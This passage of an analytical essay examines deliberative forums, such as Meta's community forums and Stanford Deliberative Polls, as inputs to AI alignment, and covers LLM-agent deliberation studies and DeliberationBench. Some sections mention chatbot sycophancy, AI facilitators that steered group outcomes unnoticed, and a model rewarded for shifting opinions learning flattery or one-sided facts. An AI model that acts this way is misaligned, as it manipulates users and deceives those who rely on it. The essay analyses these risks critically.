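Researchers could fill some of these gaps with data they already have. The wearables forum asked people to rate three designs, which have a natural order from most to least machine control: glasses that decide when to record, glasses that ask permission first, and glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to. After deliberation the average ratings were 2.4, 5.6 and 8.6, which fit that order, but some individuals' ratings may not. Someone might reasonably think that constant requests for permission are worse than either alternative. To calculate S, researchers would need each person's three ratings and a rule for ties.

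It also matters whether participants' answers are consistent with each other. After the wearables forum, 67.9% agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, and 38.9% agreed that governments should decide. These figures add up to 106.8%, so at least 6.8% of participants agreed with both. They may have meant that governments should set limits within which people can choose, or they may have contradicted themselves. The figures from before the forum, 59.2% and 31.6%, don't require any overlap.

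Using the Deliberative Reason Index would take more planning. The 2023 survey asked people whether they agreed with general statements about AI, for example that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data. But a few such statements are unlikely to cover the main reasons for and against the proposals.

### From a forum to a product

The 2023 forum asked whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve their experience, and Meta has since linked the forum's result on this question to its products. The table shows how much participants' average support changed compared with the control group's, on the 0 to 10 scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

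| Chatbots should use past conversations… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| if the user is informed | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.90* | 0.00 |
| if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |

In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (April 2024), Meta said only that its teams had been reviewing the findings. Its *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know, and says that this informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory. Meta also credits the forum with guiding features such as user notifications.

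The trail ends there. Meta does not name the products, say when it made the decisions or describe what it would otherwise have done.

Deliberation also contributed little to the consensus that Meta cites. In the first survey, the control groups' average support for using past conversations with the user's knowledge was already between 6.8 and 7.6 out of 10 in every country. Meta could have learned this from an ordinary poll. Deliberation made people more opposed to using conversations without telling the user, and more supportive of using them when users could see and delete their history. Meta's account mentions notifications and user controls, which is consistent with these changes, but does not mention deleting the history.

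Meta is more specific about an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse, its virtual-reality worlds. It says on its general page about the forums that this one played "a direct role" in adding mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public worlds. The only evidence for this link is still Meta's own statement.

### Who pays and who sets the agenda

A company that pays for a forum has an interest in the result. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examine the purpose, design and outcomes of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The purpose is worth examining separately because a well-run discussion can still address the wrong question.

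Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and it decides which topics are important, difficult and broad enough for a forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the questions at the industry forum on agents as ones that "the AI industry is considering".

The wording of the options can matter as much as the topic. All three designs in the wearables forum take the wearer's point of view. The most cautious, which 85.5% supported afterwards, is that "I should control" when the glasses record. None of the three gives the people being filmed any say. Participants raised this concern themselves, and one objected that constant recording would disrespect people who "may not want to be captured". But their ratings could not show how many wanted a rule to protect bystanders. None of the four markers would reveal this omission,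 since researchers calculate them from the options and facts that the organisers provide.

Outside groups reviewed the agents forum's briefing materials for balance and accuracy. They included the Center for Democracy and Technology, academics at two Indian universities, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which also advised the forum and so was not fully independent. Stanford publishes the final reports, which makes it harder for a sponsor to hide an unwelcome result. These safeguards protect against one-sided arguments, but less so against a missing option, because reviewers can find the arguments for and against every listed proposal fair even when an option has been left out. The great majority of participants in the wearables forum found it valuable, but 20% agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

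After deliberation, more people in all ten national groups across the 2023, 2024 and wearables forums saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives. The rise ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. This result suits the companies involved, but it doesn't prove bias, because people may have learned about uses they hadn't known of. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a Stanford publications page, summarises a controlled study by Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and others in which people also became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific uses. Repeating the same poll with a different tone, as Sanders proposes, would be a good test for bias, especially if the companies' critics wrote one of the briefings.

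The sponsor would still decide what to do with the results even if the briefing were perfect. Aviv Ovadya, who observed Meta's process from the inside, called it a valuable proof of concept in a 2023 article reposted by The Living Library. But he argued that a truly democratic process would give participants more power and be more open to the public.

Public bodies can commission such events too. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county still chose the question, but residents can vote out officials who ignore their recommendations, whereas chatbot users cannot vote out the leaders of the company that makes the chatbot.

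## AI models compared with deliberating people

Researchers now also use surveys from human forums to evaluate AI. Some give the same questionnaires to language models and check whether a group of models deliberates as people do. Others check whether a conversation with a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll does.

The comparison matters in practice because developers are building agents to take people's places in discussions, as Google DeepMind did in its budget experiment. *HABERMOLT* calls this "AI-delegated deliberation". These studies also let researchers test the markers in ways they can't with citizens, by filling a discussion with copies of one participant or hiding everyone else's arguments from a participant.

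### Groups of five agents

Flechtner compares people with AI agents across 1,980 runs. Each run used five agents and one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, such as Swiss health care or the future of an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The agents answered the assembly's survey, spoke in turn for two rounds, and answered the survey again.

In a third of the runs, the agents skipped the discussion and answered twice, which shows how much their scores change without it. In another third, the agents received only an instruction to deliberate. The remaining runs added detailed advice, such as engaging with others' arguments and not rushing into agreement. Of the eleven configurations, nine used a single model and two mixed models from different developers.

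The agents scored about as well as people on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index. On its scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 2.94, compared with 2.98 for speakers at Europolis.

The AI models' reasons and preferences became only slightly more consistent with each other. With the detailed instructions, discussion raised the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) by about 0.03, compared with about 0.10 among people in the 12 assemblies. With the short instructions, the effect was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

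Even the gain of 0.03 is uncertain. One statistical test suggests that it wasn't due to chance, but the 95% interval, which allows for a different choice of topics, runs from −0.004 to 0.076. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which presents the same runs, notes that the effects are not statistically significant after correction at the level of topics. Discussion may have helped on average on these 12 topics but might not help on 12 others.

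The two gains are not directly comparable either. Flechtner measured the agents' gain against runs without discussion, whereas the human figure is only a before-and-after rise. The people also had far more time and heard from experts, while the agents heard only from one another. The results therefore don't show that models gain a third as much as people would from the same experience.

The agents' largest gain, about 0.24, was on the Fremantle bridge. Discussion lowered their scores on Swiss health care and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that models do better on concrete local questions than on ethically contested ones. This is plausible, but the effects on single topics are too uncertain to establish it. The bridge question also involved values, since some residents considered the bridge irreplaceable heritage and others didn't want the town tied to its past.

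The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and others from late 2025. Developers have released several generations since then, so the scores may not describe current models.

### What a high score means in a group that starts out alike

Flechtner uses the same survey answers to measure how much a group's members differ, treating each participant's answers as a point and averaging the distances between all pairs of points. Human groups averaged 18.8 before deliberation and 17.6 afterwards. The agents started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human level, and moved slightly further apart. Mixing models from different developers raised the starting figure only to about 9.5.

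Part of this gap comes from the design. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model, given the same instructions and run at a setting that minimises randomness, whereas assemblies recruit members by lot partly to get a range of views. Copies also have little room to converge, so their slight drift apart is weak evidence for Flechtner's view that models reverse the human pattern.

The lack of diversity changes what a DRI score means. Suppose three copies of Ana, the resident who most wanted to stop burning fossil fuels, hold a meeting about the boiler. All their answers match, so every gap between agreement on reasons and agreement on preferences is 0, and the group scores a perfect 1. Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose views differed, scored only 0.4 after their meeting.

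A rise in the score can be just as meaningless, because it can happen in a group that never disagreed about anything. If one copy of Ana accidentally ranks the repair above the gas boiler, its ranking has a correlation of only 0.5 with each of the others, and the group's DRI falls to 0.33. When the copy corrects the mistake, the DRI returns to 1, a rise of 0.67.

Unlike the correlation that Niemeyer and Dryzek first used, the DRI doesn't give a group a lower score for agreeing about nearly everything, so a group with nothing to reconcile gets the highest score. Researchers therefore need to know how much the members disagreed at the start before they take a high or rising DRI as a sign that the group worked through its differences.

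A meeting of like-minded neighbours could score well for the same reason as the copies of Ana, and so could a forum whose dissenters had left. Researchers could easily publish how diverse the participants' views were at the start next to every DRI score, since they already have the participants' answers.

The transcripts fit this explanation. Flechtner found that the agents acknowledged one another's points and built elaborate policies together, but rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of the same view.

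### Giving the agents different opinions

Flechtner also tried to create the missing diversity, in a pilot of 60 deliberations on three topics with two models. An algorithm sorted real assembly members into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A language model then described each cluster's outlook, and each of the five agents received one description as its own outlook.

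Diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve (the estimated effect was −0.058, which could easily be due to chance). Agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, while agreement on preferences hardly changed. When people discussed the same topics, both kinds of agreement rose, and agreement on preferences rose more. Flechtner infers that the agents tended to adjust their reasons to fit their preferences, whereas people do the reverse.

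The pilot is too small and artificial to support that conclusion. Agents had instructions to adopt their assigned viewpoint "consistently" in the discussion and the surveys, which discouraged them from changing their minds. The descriptions also exaggerated the disagreement, because they focused on the five statements where a cluster differed most from the average. On energy, three of the five agents represented clusters that together contained only five of the 29 people.

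Still, the pilot separates two claims. A rise in DRI can show that a group's members reconciled their differences only if the group is diverse, but adding diversity doesn't make the score rise.

### Single models against people who had deliberated

Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), whose results Flechtner summarises, tested 54 models one at a time. They gave each model the surveys from 24 deliberations and compared its answers with those of the 526 people who had taken part. Models averaged 0.18 on the DRI and people 0.34, with people scoring higher in 19 of the 24 cases. The newest models with step-by-step reasoning did not reliably beat the others.

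An earlier paper by Veri and Niemeyer, *Triage Against the Machine*, tested AI on the regulation of human genome editing and concluded that it "dramatically fails" to match human deliberation. In the larger study, people consistently outperformed 23 of the 54 models, but the other 31 did about as well as people on average.

The comparison also favours the people, because they answered after deliberating with their group, while the models had not seen a transcript. A citizen who had not taken part might also have scored below the participants, so a model's low score may reflect absence from the discussion rather than poor reasoning. Researchers could check this by scoring such citizens in the same way. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) includes the human data from all 24 cases and a tool for giving the surveys to new models.

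### Replaying a South Korean poll

In 2017, participants in a South Korean Deliberative Poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the poll with six models, some newer than Flechtner's. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

For each model, the researchers created 498 agents from real respondents' records, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides, answered again, and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. In a separate "sealed monologue" condition, each agent spoke the same number of times but saw only its own earlier statements.

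The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
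| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but after discussion, a majority in each of the six simulations favored stopping it.

The monologues ended within 9 points of the discussions, which means much of the change in views didn't depend on hearing anyone else. The New Haven and Uppsala experiments didn't compare discussion with working alone. The jurors in Bloomfield and Scotland also changed their views most before the final discussion phase, so change without discussion is not a failure in itself. But those jurors were hearing new evidence, whereas the agents received none after the summaries.

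The agents may instead have been moving towards positions that their model tends to produce anyway. In separate debates on environmental and family policy, groups of GPT-6-sol agents usually reached about the same position whether they had all started on one side, all on the other, or evenly split.

Jang and colleagues also showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. When the argument was labeled as the agent's own previous statement, 93% of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides, compared with 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to a fellow participant. All six models gave an argument less weight when it came from another participant than when it had no source, which is a serious defect in a deliberator.

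The quality of the talk did not reflect any of this. In the policy debates, other AI models scored the monologues at least as highly as the discussions for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored at least as well as other groups on every measure except concern for the common good. These scores are rough, since two human coders barely agreed on how well speakers had justified their views. But they support the objection by Niemeyer and colleagues that high-quality talk doesn't prove that people have weighed the considerations.

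Among people, the quality of discussion may be more informative. *Beyond Polarization* linked 6,232 statements from an event with 116 groups to participants' survey answers. The support that speakers expressed predicted how their group's opinion later shifted. This link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when they introduced new arguments.

The table also leaves out the largest change in the real panel, a fall in the share of undecided members from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end. Support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, even though its share among those with an opinion barely changed. A measure that excludes undecided people can miss much of the effect of deliberation.

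The simulation was much simpler than the original, which included expert presentations, moderators and a three-day session. More complete simulations might do better. For now, Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments for people to consider. Flechtner would also limit models to supporting roles, such as translation and prompts for reflection. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should assist human deliberators rather than replace them.

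### Chatbots and Deliberative Polls

*DeliberationBench* tests how AI models influence people, not how the models themselves deliberate. Its 4,088 American participants gave their opinions on proposals from one of 12 topics before and after talking to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average.

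The study used 65 proposals from four earlier Deliberative Polls. Thirty-six came from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and the rest from America in One Room and two later polls in the same series, on climate and democratic reform. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chats with the change in the original poll.

The two sets of changes were positively correlated, both for Meta's questions and for the others. The control group showed no significant correlation, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered, not just using a chatbot. But the control group was much smaller, so a similar correlation would have been harder to detect.

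The standard deviation of opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, grew by about 0.1 after the chats, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans did not change significantly after the chats, but it had narrowed by 0.31 in the polls.

Talking to a chatbot and taking part in a Deliberative Poll can move average opinion in the same direction, even if individuals move apart in only one of them. Suppose ten people start at 5 on the scale. After talking to a chatbot, six move up to 7 and four move down to 4. The average rises to 5.8, which might closely match the result of a Deliberative Poll, but people who had agreed are now divided.

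The wider spread is not conclusive evidence of bad influence. The increase did not differ significantly from the change in the control group, although it came close. *Beyond Polarization* also found that deliberation widens the spread on some issues. The unchanged gap between the parties differs more clearly from the polls' results.

One possible reason is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers suggest this but did not test it. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) offers some support. In that experiment, the chatbot either represented the participant's own party and disagreed with them, or represented the other party and agreed with them. These conversations reduced polarisation, so an ordinary chatbot may fail to do so partly because it seldom goes against what people expect.

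Users' ratings are a poor guide to a chatbot's influence. Participants in *DeliberationBench* rated GPT-5 lower than other models on most qualities, yet the six models changed opinions by similar amounts. More worryingly, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that when AI systems facilitated group discussions, participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator steered the outcome. They also praised the AI facilitators for including everyone, although participation had not become more equal.

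### Deliberated shifts as a standard

*DeliberationBench* treats a match with the polls as evidence that a chatbot's influence is beneficial. One reason is that people who disagree about an issue such as taxes will not agree on which way a chatbot should move opinion, but they may agree that balanced discussion is a fair way to change minds.

That is a good argument for Deliberative Polls, but it applies poorly to the benchmark, which compares the direction of the changes and not the procedure that produced them. A chatbot could score very well by inventing statistics in favour of every proposal that had gained support in the polls. The paper acknowledges that similar changes may have different causes, and treats a match only as initial evidence.

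Another reason is that poll participants learn facts and hear opposing views, so their changes of opinion are better informed. The paper acknowledges that the measured changes include some noise, so the change on any one proposal is an imprecise standard for good influence. But noise also tends to weaken measured correlations, so the true link may be stronger than the one the study found.

The paper also argues that Deliberative Polls respect people's autonomy, because participants mainly change their minds for reasons they endorse. But conformity or the organisers' outlook could produce similar changes, and the four markers were supposed to help establish whether participants' reasons were their own. The benchmark assumes that the polls improved opinions without using any of the markers to check. Giving chatbot users a knowledge quiz and a DRI survey would at least show whether they had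 learned anything and whether their reasons and preferences fitted together better.

The researchers do not want developers to train models to reproduce the opinion changes seen in the polls. If a company rewarded a model for changing users' opinions in the same way, the model would learn whatever methods did so most reliably, which might be flattery or one-sided facts. Its score would improve even as its influence became less like deliberation.

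Such training would also penalise a model for informing people better than the poll did. For example, the 2021 climate poll asked about new nuclear plants. If their expected cost had since doubled, a chatbot that gave the new figure might rightly reduce support for a proposal that had gained support in the poll. The researchers left immigration out of the benchmark because the relevant information had changed too much since the last poll.

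They propose investigating large differences from the polls one by one, and being especially suspicious when a change benefits the company that makes the model. This is sensible, but the investigators would have to decide whether the chatbot's information was accurate and whether it justified the change of opinion. That would mean judging the content of people's views, which relying on a fair procedure was meant to avoid.

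## Whether higher markers mean better preferences

Suppose a forum raises all four markers, and a control group shows that the forum caused the rise. The AI developer who commissioned the forum must then decide whether the answers from before or after the discussion should shape the model. The higher scores are a reason to use the later answers only if higher scores go with better preferences. More data can't settle whether they do until people agree on what makes one preference better than another.

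### What each marker offers a developer

People who rate a chatbot's answers sometimes choose the worse one because they believe something false. A rater who thinks antibiotics cure colds will mark down a chatbot that correctly says they don't, and training on this rating pushes the model towards the error. A forum that raises the knowledge marker could remove some of these mistakes, at least on the facts it covers.

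Single-peaked rankings also help with a different problem, combining many people's preferences in RLHF. Developers usually train a reward model, which gives each possible answer one number, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that this procedure combines many people's ratings in a way that is hard to see and may be flawed. Single numbers also cannot represent a majority cycle. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, A would need a higher number than itself.

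Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A-B-C |
| 4 | A-C-B |
| 9 | B-C-A |
| 4 | C-A-B |
| 2 | C-B-A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. The Borda count, which gives an option two points for every first place and one for every second place, elects C. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A over B. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and elects B. Some standard forms of RLHF in effect use the Borda count, so a developer could train a model towards C without deciding that C should win.

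A higher S would make such cycles less likely, but a developer who kept using the same method could still overrule a majority. Suppose three people in the town rank coal first, gas second and wind last, and two people rank gas first, wind second and coal last. All five rankings fit one line, and coal beats each of the other options by three votes to two. Yet gas, which may be a decent compromise, wins the Borda count with 7 points to coal's 6.

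The surveys behind the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) could show a developer why people disagree. Two people may both dislike a chatbot's medical answer, one because it is wrong and the other because it is frightening, and a single rating hides the difference. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a design in which principles take the place of voters. People would judge how well each answer meets each principle, and the developer would train a separate score for each principle and then a rule for combining the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review of research in this area, describes alignment as partly a search for fair ways to include people's different values. If the surveys showed that a dispute was about values and not facts, a company might do better to offer several versions of its model than to look for one answer.

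More consistent answers would also suit RLHF, which treats each rating as a real preference plus some random error. The more consistent people's answers are, the less the model depends on the wording of a question or the day someone answered it. But Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind inconsistent answers "correspond to anything real in the world", and whether correcting for inconsistency might remove valuable information.

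All this makes the later answers easier to train on. It doesn't make them right.

### An accurate briefing that misleads

This example uses the town's nine voters again, whose rankings formed a cycle. This time, the coal plant is cheap but often breaks down, and the voters have said in a survey how much they care about three aims.

| Group (three people each) | Aims, most important first | Ranking before | Ranking after |
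|---|---|---|---|
| Coal supporters | Low bills, no power cuts, low emissions | C-G-W | C-G-W |
| Gas supporters | No power cuts, low emissions, low bills | G-W-C | G-W-C |
| Wind supporters | Low emissions, no power cuts, low bills | W-C-G | W-G-C |

The wind supporters rank gas last because they distrust the gas company. Then everyone reads a briefing in which every sentence is true. It says that a gas plant would rarely break down and would emit half as much carbon dioxide as the coal plant. It leaves out that the wells and pipelines supplying the town leak so much methane that gas would warm the climate more than coal. The wind supporters move gas up to second.

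On a five-question quiz about the briefing, the average score rises from two to four. S rises from 0.67 to 1. The DRI rises too, because the agreement between two people's rankings now more closely matches the agreement between their aims. Wind and gas supporters have fairly similar aims (a correlation of 0.5), and the correlation between their rankings rises from −0.5 to 0.5. Wind and coal supporters have opposite aims and now have opposite rankings. By the simpler formula, the group's DRI rises from 0.25 to a perfect 1.

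The cycle has disappeared and gas wins. But the wind supporters care most about cutting emissions, and they have replaced a ranking that served this aim with one that doesn't. This is a change for the worse by their own values, since they would reverse it if they heard about the leaks. Checking the briefing for errors would not have helped, because it contains none.

A political campaign might make people's rankings fit one line in a similar way. Before Australia's 1999 referendum, monarchists and supporters of a directly elected president both attacked the proposed model as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this message may explain why rankings already fitted one line so well when the Australian Deliberative Poll began. This conjecture is awkward because the line would have to put the Queen at the least elitist end. Still, a slogan that leads people to compare the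 options in one way could plausibly raise S without improving anyone's judgment.

### Better thinking with lower scores

If the town's voters learned about the methane leaks, the wind supporters would return to their first ranking. On the same survey, S would fall back to 0.67 and the DRI to 0.25, and the cycle would reappear. The voters would know more than they did at the start, but neither score would be higher.

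Scores can also fall when a group hears from people it had overlooked. Suppose a developer asks twelve adults what a chatbot should send to the parents of a teenager who uses it: nothing, an alert when a conversation seems worrying, or the full record. The adults treat the question as a trade-off between privacy and safety, and all their rankings fit on a single line from one to the other.

| Ranking | Before | After |
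|---|---|---|
| Nothing, alerts, full record | 5 | 4 |
| Nothing, full record, alerts | 0 | 1 |
| Alerts, full record, nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Full record, alerts, nothing | 4 | 1 |
| Full record, nothing, alerts | 0 | 3 |

At first, alerts beat both of the other options. Then some teenagers tell the group that alerts would be the worst choice for them, because they would never know which remark might trigger one, whereas under either of the other rules they would at least know what to expect. Four of the adults are persuaded and move alerts to last place.

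S falls from 1 to 0.67, and the group's majority preferences now form a cycle. Sending nothing beats alerts eight to four, alerts beat the full record seven to five, and the full record beats sending nothing seven to five. The adults could agree on a single trade-off only while they ignored the teenagers the rule was for. The developer now has a harder decision, but also a reason to look for a fourth option, such as alerts whose triggers the teenagers know in advance.

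Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a dialogue that made progress without a shared dimension. In Colorado, 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, met regularly to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. The activists saw the epidemic as a public health issue, the Christians saw it as a moral one, and each side rejected the other's framing. But they agreed that prevention had to suit communities with a range of moral views. The measures they accepted included moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay people, which the Christians still disliked.

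A thoughtful person may sometimes be unable to rank the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone might arrive at a forum with a quick answer and leave without one, having understood what they would give up with each choice. S would fall because this person would no longer have a favourite.

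Lasting disagreement can also be useful when a group has to predict something. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (Estlund and Landemore, 2018) discusses research on "positive dissensus". If the evidence supports several explanations about equally well, a group predicts better by keeping all of them and combining their forecasts than by settling on one. Many questions about AI depend partly on forecasts, such as what teenagers would do if their parents received alerts.

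### Uncovering desires or forming new ones

At the apartment block's meeting, Ben already wanted low emissions and a quiet courtyard. When he learned that the heat pump was quiet, he ranked it higher because it served desires he already had. Another resident might listen to the tenant who sleeps next to the boiler room and begin to care about a noise that she will never hear herself. She would seem to have acquired a new desire, but in practice it is hard to tell, because she may always have wanted to be considerate and not known about the tenant.

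The difference matters if a developer says that its model's values are based on what people already want. Ben's new ranking fits that claim. People who weren't at the meeting but also want quiet and low emissions would probably change their minds too if they learned the same fact. The other resident's new concern is harder to generalize. If 300 participants come to care about something over a weekend and the rest of the country doesn't, a model built on the participants' preferences serves desires that most of its users don't have.

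The developer might still be right to use those preferences, because the new concern might be a good one. But the developer would then have to defend the concern on its merits, and could no longer appeal to existing desires or avoid judging the participants' conclusions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Developers could deal with changes that come from learning by aiming for the preferences people would have if they knew more. But people's values also change in ways that leave them no better informed, such as when they adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment or deliberately take up a new way of life. It is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The markers offer little help, because someone who has adapted completely to a bad situation may hold very consistent views about it.

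Researchers could partly distinguish the two by reporting changes in values and in factual beliefs separately. If people's values stay the same while their beliefs and rankings change, the forum has probably helped them see what they already wanted. The jury on the Bloomfield Track, the Australian rainforest road, fits this description fairly well. Dryzek and Niemeyer report that no juror took a position hostile to the environment or to the local community, before or after deliberation. Many at first believed that helping one meant harming the other, but that belief weakened. Most of the twelve jurors leaned towards conservation from the start, however, so the case is weak evidence about groups whose values clash.

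### What makes a preference better

On one view, a decision deserves respect if everyone had an equal chance to influence it, whether or not it is correct. The markers would then hardly matter, because a fair discussion that left every score unchanged would have as much authority as one that raised them all. Estlund and Landemore object that a coin toss also gives everyone an equal chance of influencing the result. They argue that anyone who prefers another process to a coin toss probably has to expect that process to make good decisions more often than chance would.

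A defender of fair process can reply that discussion, unlike a coin flip, shows participants respect because others listen to their reasons. That difference matters to participants, but most of a chatbot's users will not have taken part, so they have more reason to ask whether the conclusions are good.

Estlund and Landemore both defend the view that decisions can be right or wrong by standards independent of the process, and that deliberation is valuable partly because it helps people find the right ones. On this view, the markers are indirect evidence of better preferences. Estlund and Landemore say better-informed people are more likely to be right, "although there is of course no guarantee". More direct evidence comes from laboratory puzzles with known answers, which groups solve faster and better when they deliberate.

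They also cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Under certain conditions, a randomly selected group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals, because people who think differently get stuck in different places. But the theorem applies to people who share a goal, and differences in basic values would make the group worse at solving the problem. It therefore gives more support to using a mixed group to work out how alerts would affect teenagers than to letting that group decide how much privacy is worth.

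Researchers can test a deliberation process on questions whose answers they know, then use it on questions whose answers they don't. This partly avoids a common objection to the approach, that nobody can check whether deliberation finds the right answers without already knowing them, in which case there is no need to deliberate. But success with puzzles is weak evidence that a process works on moral questions, where developers most need help.

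In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that there is always a true preference to find. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who already owned one wanted $7.12 to give it up. The gap seems irrational, but that doesn't show which price is wrong. A discussion might make the students' answers consistent by bringing everyone to $5, without anyone having discovered what the mug was really worth to them.

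Perfect reasoning might not help either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria, and then give him complete information, unlimited powers of thought and perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health, but he may not be able to work out by logic how to weigh enjoyment against health. If he can't, he makes no mistake by still picking the more prominent one.

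They accept that some choices are plain errors, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Deliberation could correct such errors. A reply, *The econ within or the econ above*, argues that the idea of purified preferences makes sense without a perfectly rational person hidden inside each of us, if rationality means that someone's attitudes fit together. This is a reasonable defence of removing contradictions. But Joe could become consistent by always choosing cake or by always choosing fruit, so consistency alone does not identify one true preference.

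Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI. They want a system to follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and everyone affected to negotiate and agree on those standards. They treat stated preferences only as information about what matters. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that wrote copyrighted stories, but that wouldn't settle whether the stories' authors should have a veto. And if most raters fail to notice some forms of discrimination, a model trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm.

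The same would be true if those raters deliberated and ended up with well-informed, single-peaked and consistent preferences that still ignored the discrimination. However, replacing preferences with standards doesn't remove the problem, because people still have to agree on the standards. If they do so in a forum, someone will have to check whether its conclusions are better than the views people brought to it. The proposal does improve the question participants answer, because asking what a good assistant should do, rather than which answer they prefer, encourages them to consider other people.

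### Markers as evidence

The markers are easier to defend if a rise in scores counts as evidence of better preferences, rather than proof, until someone finds a reason to discount it. The evidence is stronger when the organisers selected participants at random and gave them balanced information.

A rise in S can be stronger evidence of better preferences when a forum has safeguards such as balanced information. Suppose that half of all forums improve people's preferences, and that S rises in 80% of those forums. If S also rises in 70% of the forums that don't improve preferences, perhaps because many of them use one-sided briefings, then a rise lifts the probability of improvement only from 50% to 53%. If balanced information cuts that 70% to 30%, the same rise lifts the probability to 73%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because estimating them would require some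 way of recognising better preferences without using the markers.

Random selection makes it harder to select only people who already agree. Estlund and Landemore describe it as the next best thing to including everyone, because a random sample is likely to contain many ways of thinking. It can still miss small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have no members in about 13% of random samples of 200 people. A sample of adults, however large, would not include the teenagers in the chatbot example.

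Balanced information addresses the weakness in the town's briefing, and organisers could also check for omissions. Before anyone used the results, critics of the winning option could tell participants the most important fact that, in the critics' view, the briefing had left out. If the rankings didn't change, the evidence would be stronger. In the town, the wind supporters would change their minds as soon as they heard the missing fact.

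This defence makes the markers less attractive, because someone has to judge which facts and interests are relevant before calling a briefing balanced, and that is a judgment about content. It is a more modest judgment than deciding which option is right, since people who disagree about gas can agree that methane leaks belong in the briefing. But if a marker can be trusted only after someone has made that judgment, the marker alone is not enough to certify a preference.

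### When the score becomes the goal

The evidence is weaker if organisers gain from a higher score. In the town, an organiser with a bonus for raising S would do best to leave out the methane leaks, and in the chatbot forum, not to invite the teenagers. Neither would require lying. The organiser could also raise the knowledge marker by taking every quiz question from the first page of the briefing. The score would then rise for reasons unrelated to better thinking.

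Consistency is especially easy to raise by dropping the people whose answers don't fit. Conitzer and colleagues worry that developers could use supposed corrections to get rid of inconvenient feedback. The worry is realistic, since Ghafouri and colleagues showed that removing inconsistent raters can reverse majority verdicts, and a company could describe such removal as quality control.

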